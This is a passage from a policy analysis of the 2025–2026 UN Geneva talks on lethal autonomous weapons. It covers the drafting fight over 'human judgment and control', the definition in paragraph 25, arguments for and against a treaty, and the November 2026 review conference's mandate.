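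For most of that time the draft's standard was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase seems to combine the American standard, the British one and the campaigners' demand for control, which may be why so many states could accept it for a while. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes delegates still debating its meaning in September 2025.

The draft's requirements also changed. The November 2024 version would have prohibited using autonomous weapons that operate without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 that prohibition was gone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) instead described human judgement and control as "needed" to keep the use of a weapon lawful, and listed measures that states "should" take to provide it. States should limit the types of target, the time, the area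 and the number of attacks, and make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a person, and that someone can switch it off in time or it can disable itself. The draft kept firm prohibitions on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and on any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit.

### The last week of talks

In the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgment". In this order, "human" applies only to "judgment", whereas previously it could apply to both nouns.

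Israel welcomed the change, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. Its delegate argued that people were likely to read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control, when they can also exercise judgment by designing a system, setting its limits and deciding to activate it. Britain supported the new word order, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses. On that view, software that keeps a drone inside a boundary is a form of control even when nobody is watching. Portugal had objected that morning that control must be inherently human. Greece and Panama preferred the old text but accepted the new one.

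Delegates also disagreed about when a person must be able to act. Ireland circulated wording under which people would remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore argued that this seemed to require constant control, which contradicts autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The argument is convincing for air defence, as the Patriot crews' experience with Iraqi missiles showed, but it does not explain why a drone that searches for trucks for two hours needs the same freedom.

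The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and attends as an observer, took a position between the two. Its delegate said that the law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in a specific attack. The delegate therefore considered the draft's measures a minimum, not optional, but Canada did not regard them as obligations that must all be met.

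The group stopped the clock on the last evening to adopt its report, so the official date is still 4 September, although the meeting ended early the next morning. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. It also said that Russia, the United States and others had managed to remove references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

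*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post account of how this happened. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that the United States and Russia each brought roughly ten legal experts to a closed meeting and rewrote the text over the last 15 hours, faster than small delegations could follow. Austria's delegate later complained openly that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, which supports the general outline of the account.

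The newspaper also reported the removal of a rule requiring human review before an attack on targets selected by AI. The draft of the previous December contained no explicit rule of this kind. The closest passage was a request that states ensure a person assesses the legal obligations, which someone could do once for a whole mission. A later draft may have gone further, but the text before the September deletions probably did not require a person to approve every target.

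Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations, set no new standard of control, and did not require "constant direct human control". If other states read it the same way, their agreement is more about the text's wording than its meaning.

### Which remote-controlled weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by an operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces the wording. A weapon that cannot attack until an operator has chosen the target falls outside this description. The ordinary law of war still applies to it, but the agreed elements neither ban nor regulate it.

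The word "capable" causes most of the difficulty. Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair said for the record that a weapon's purpose and main function do not count, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on them. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to a United Nations transcript. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so a weapon can be semi-autonomous under that definition but autonomous under the Geneva group's. The Altius drone may be an example, if it can attack by itself but its users always approve the strike.

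The test in the EU's funding rule is whether a person could control the weapon, while the test in the Geneva text is whether the weapon could operate without that person. The table applies both tests to the kinds of weapons discussed earlier.

| Weapon | Could the EU fund pay for a European version? | Autonomous under paragraph 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper with a laser-guided missile | Yes | No, because the crew selects the target |
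| Attack drone that steers itself to a truck its pilot has marked | Yes | No, if it cannot switch to another target |
| Remote-controlled gun with an automatic mode | Probably, because a person can control it | Yes, because it can fire without one |
| Air-defence missiles with an automatic mode | Yes, as a defensive countermeasure | Yes, if they can also hit a crewed aircraft |
| Drone with no link that searches for people | No | Yes |

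Under a capability test, the rules would still cover a remote-controlled gun with an automatic mode even if an army ordered its soldiers to leave that mode off. It is less clear whether they would cover a gun whose maker had locked the mode in software, since an engineer could unlock it. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid this dispute would have a reason to build a gun that physically cannot fire without an operator's command.

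Under a further exception the chair explained, a weapon is apparently not autonomous if the people planning the attack have identified a specific group of targets, such as one formation, and it attacks only that group. It is autonomous if they have given it only a category of target and it decides which objects to attack. Like the American rule on target groups, this leaves some cases in doubt. In Operation Spiderweb, the bombers on one airfield seem to be a specific group, but a drone that attacks anything shaped like a bomber is using a category, even if it hits the same aircraft.

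Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, finds another uncertainty in the paragraph. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which a weapon needs to work. The new text covers components "operating together". The old wording clearly excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Sari argues that under the new wording, parts of a network of sensors and software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon because they could contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to review their legality. The chair thought the two versions meant the same thing. The question matters for systems like Britain's Digital Targeting Web, in which the camera that finds a target, the software that identifies it and the weapon that attacks it may change from one attack to the next.

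None of this would have protected the people killed at Uruzgan, in Kabul or, according to published accounts, in Minab. In each case people approved the attack and the weapon went where they had sent it. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. The draft does not cover a staff officer who accepts a target from a computer and sends a cruise missile to its coordinates.

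### The case for a treaty and the case against

States that want a treaty argue that the existing law of war was written for people who make decisions about targets and is too general for machines that make them. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September. Panama argued that if an autonomous weapon carries out an attack that would be a war crime, a court has to find a person responsible for the decision, which is difficult if no person controlled the attack. Many of these states also think time is short because armies are already using such weapons.

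Russia's delegate told the same meeting that international law already applies in full to weapons with AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He expected these weapons to reduce harm in war. He also said human control was important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. The United States prefers voluntary standards to a treaty, according to Jurist. During the drafting, Israel mainly wanted to avoid a requirement of continuous control and obligations brought in from outside the law of war.

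The opponents are right that the law already forbids using a machine to attack civilians, since distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon. But two governments can accept all three rules and still disagree on whether an officer may release a drone for two hours over a public road. A treaty could settle that question, but the elements agreed in September would not. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate pointed out that the measures under discussion set no maximum area or time. A treaty with only these elements would require states to have limits without specifying what they are.

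ICRC (2026), a working paper for the final session, recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge becomes a military target only through its use or location, which software would have to judge at the time. On 3 December, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the committee's law blog, renewed the call for the ban. These limits would be easier to apply than "meaningful human control", because investigators would mainly need to know what the weapon was built and used to attack. They would still have to establish whether an operator or the software had fired.

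The Washington Post noted that the deleted clauses resembled rules in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive, so the United States had opposed internationally some of what it required at home. The two positions can be consistent, because a government may want the freedom to change its own rules, and the president had ordered a revision of the directive in June. But campaigners such as Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch see a pattern in which Washington supports voluntary guidelines wherever it wants to keep a technological lead.

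### The November conference

Supporters of a treaty had a numerical advantage going into the convention's review conference. By the end of the September session, 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, had backed negotiations on the basis of the group's work. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Only three of the seven are EU members, although the Parliament had asked for a common position eight years earlier.

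On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that six days later 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee in favour of moving to negotiations. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

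That vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. If most of those states belong to the convention, they make up a clear majority of its members, but under the consensus rule a majority cannot adopt anything.

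The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its members agreed instead that the experts would "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Members will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

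Thöni and the Swiss government called this a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that it could be seen as a disappointment, since Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" (quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The mandate is firmer than the previous one because the experts must now write an instrument, not just its elements. But states that oppose a treaty gave up very little, because they can still block one in 2028.

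Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that chose to join it. Governments that lose patience could negotiate outside the convention, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single country could then veto the text, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, all EU members that border Russia or its ally Belarus, have left the landmine treaty since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.
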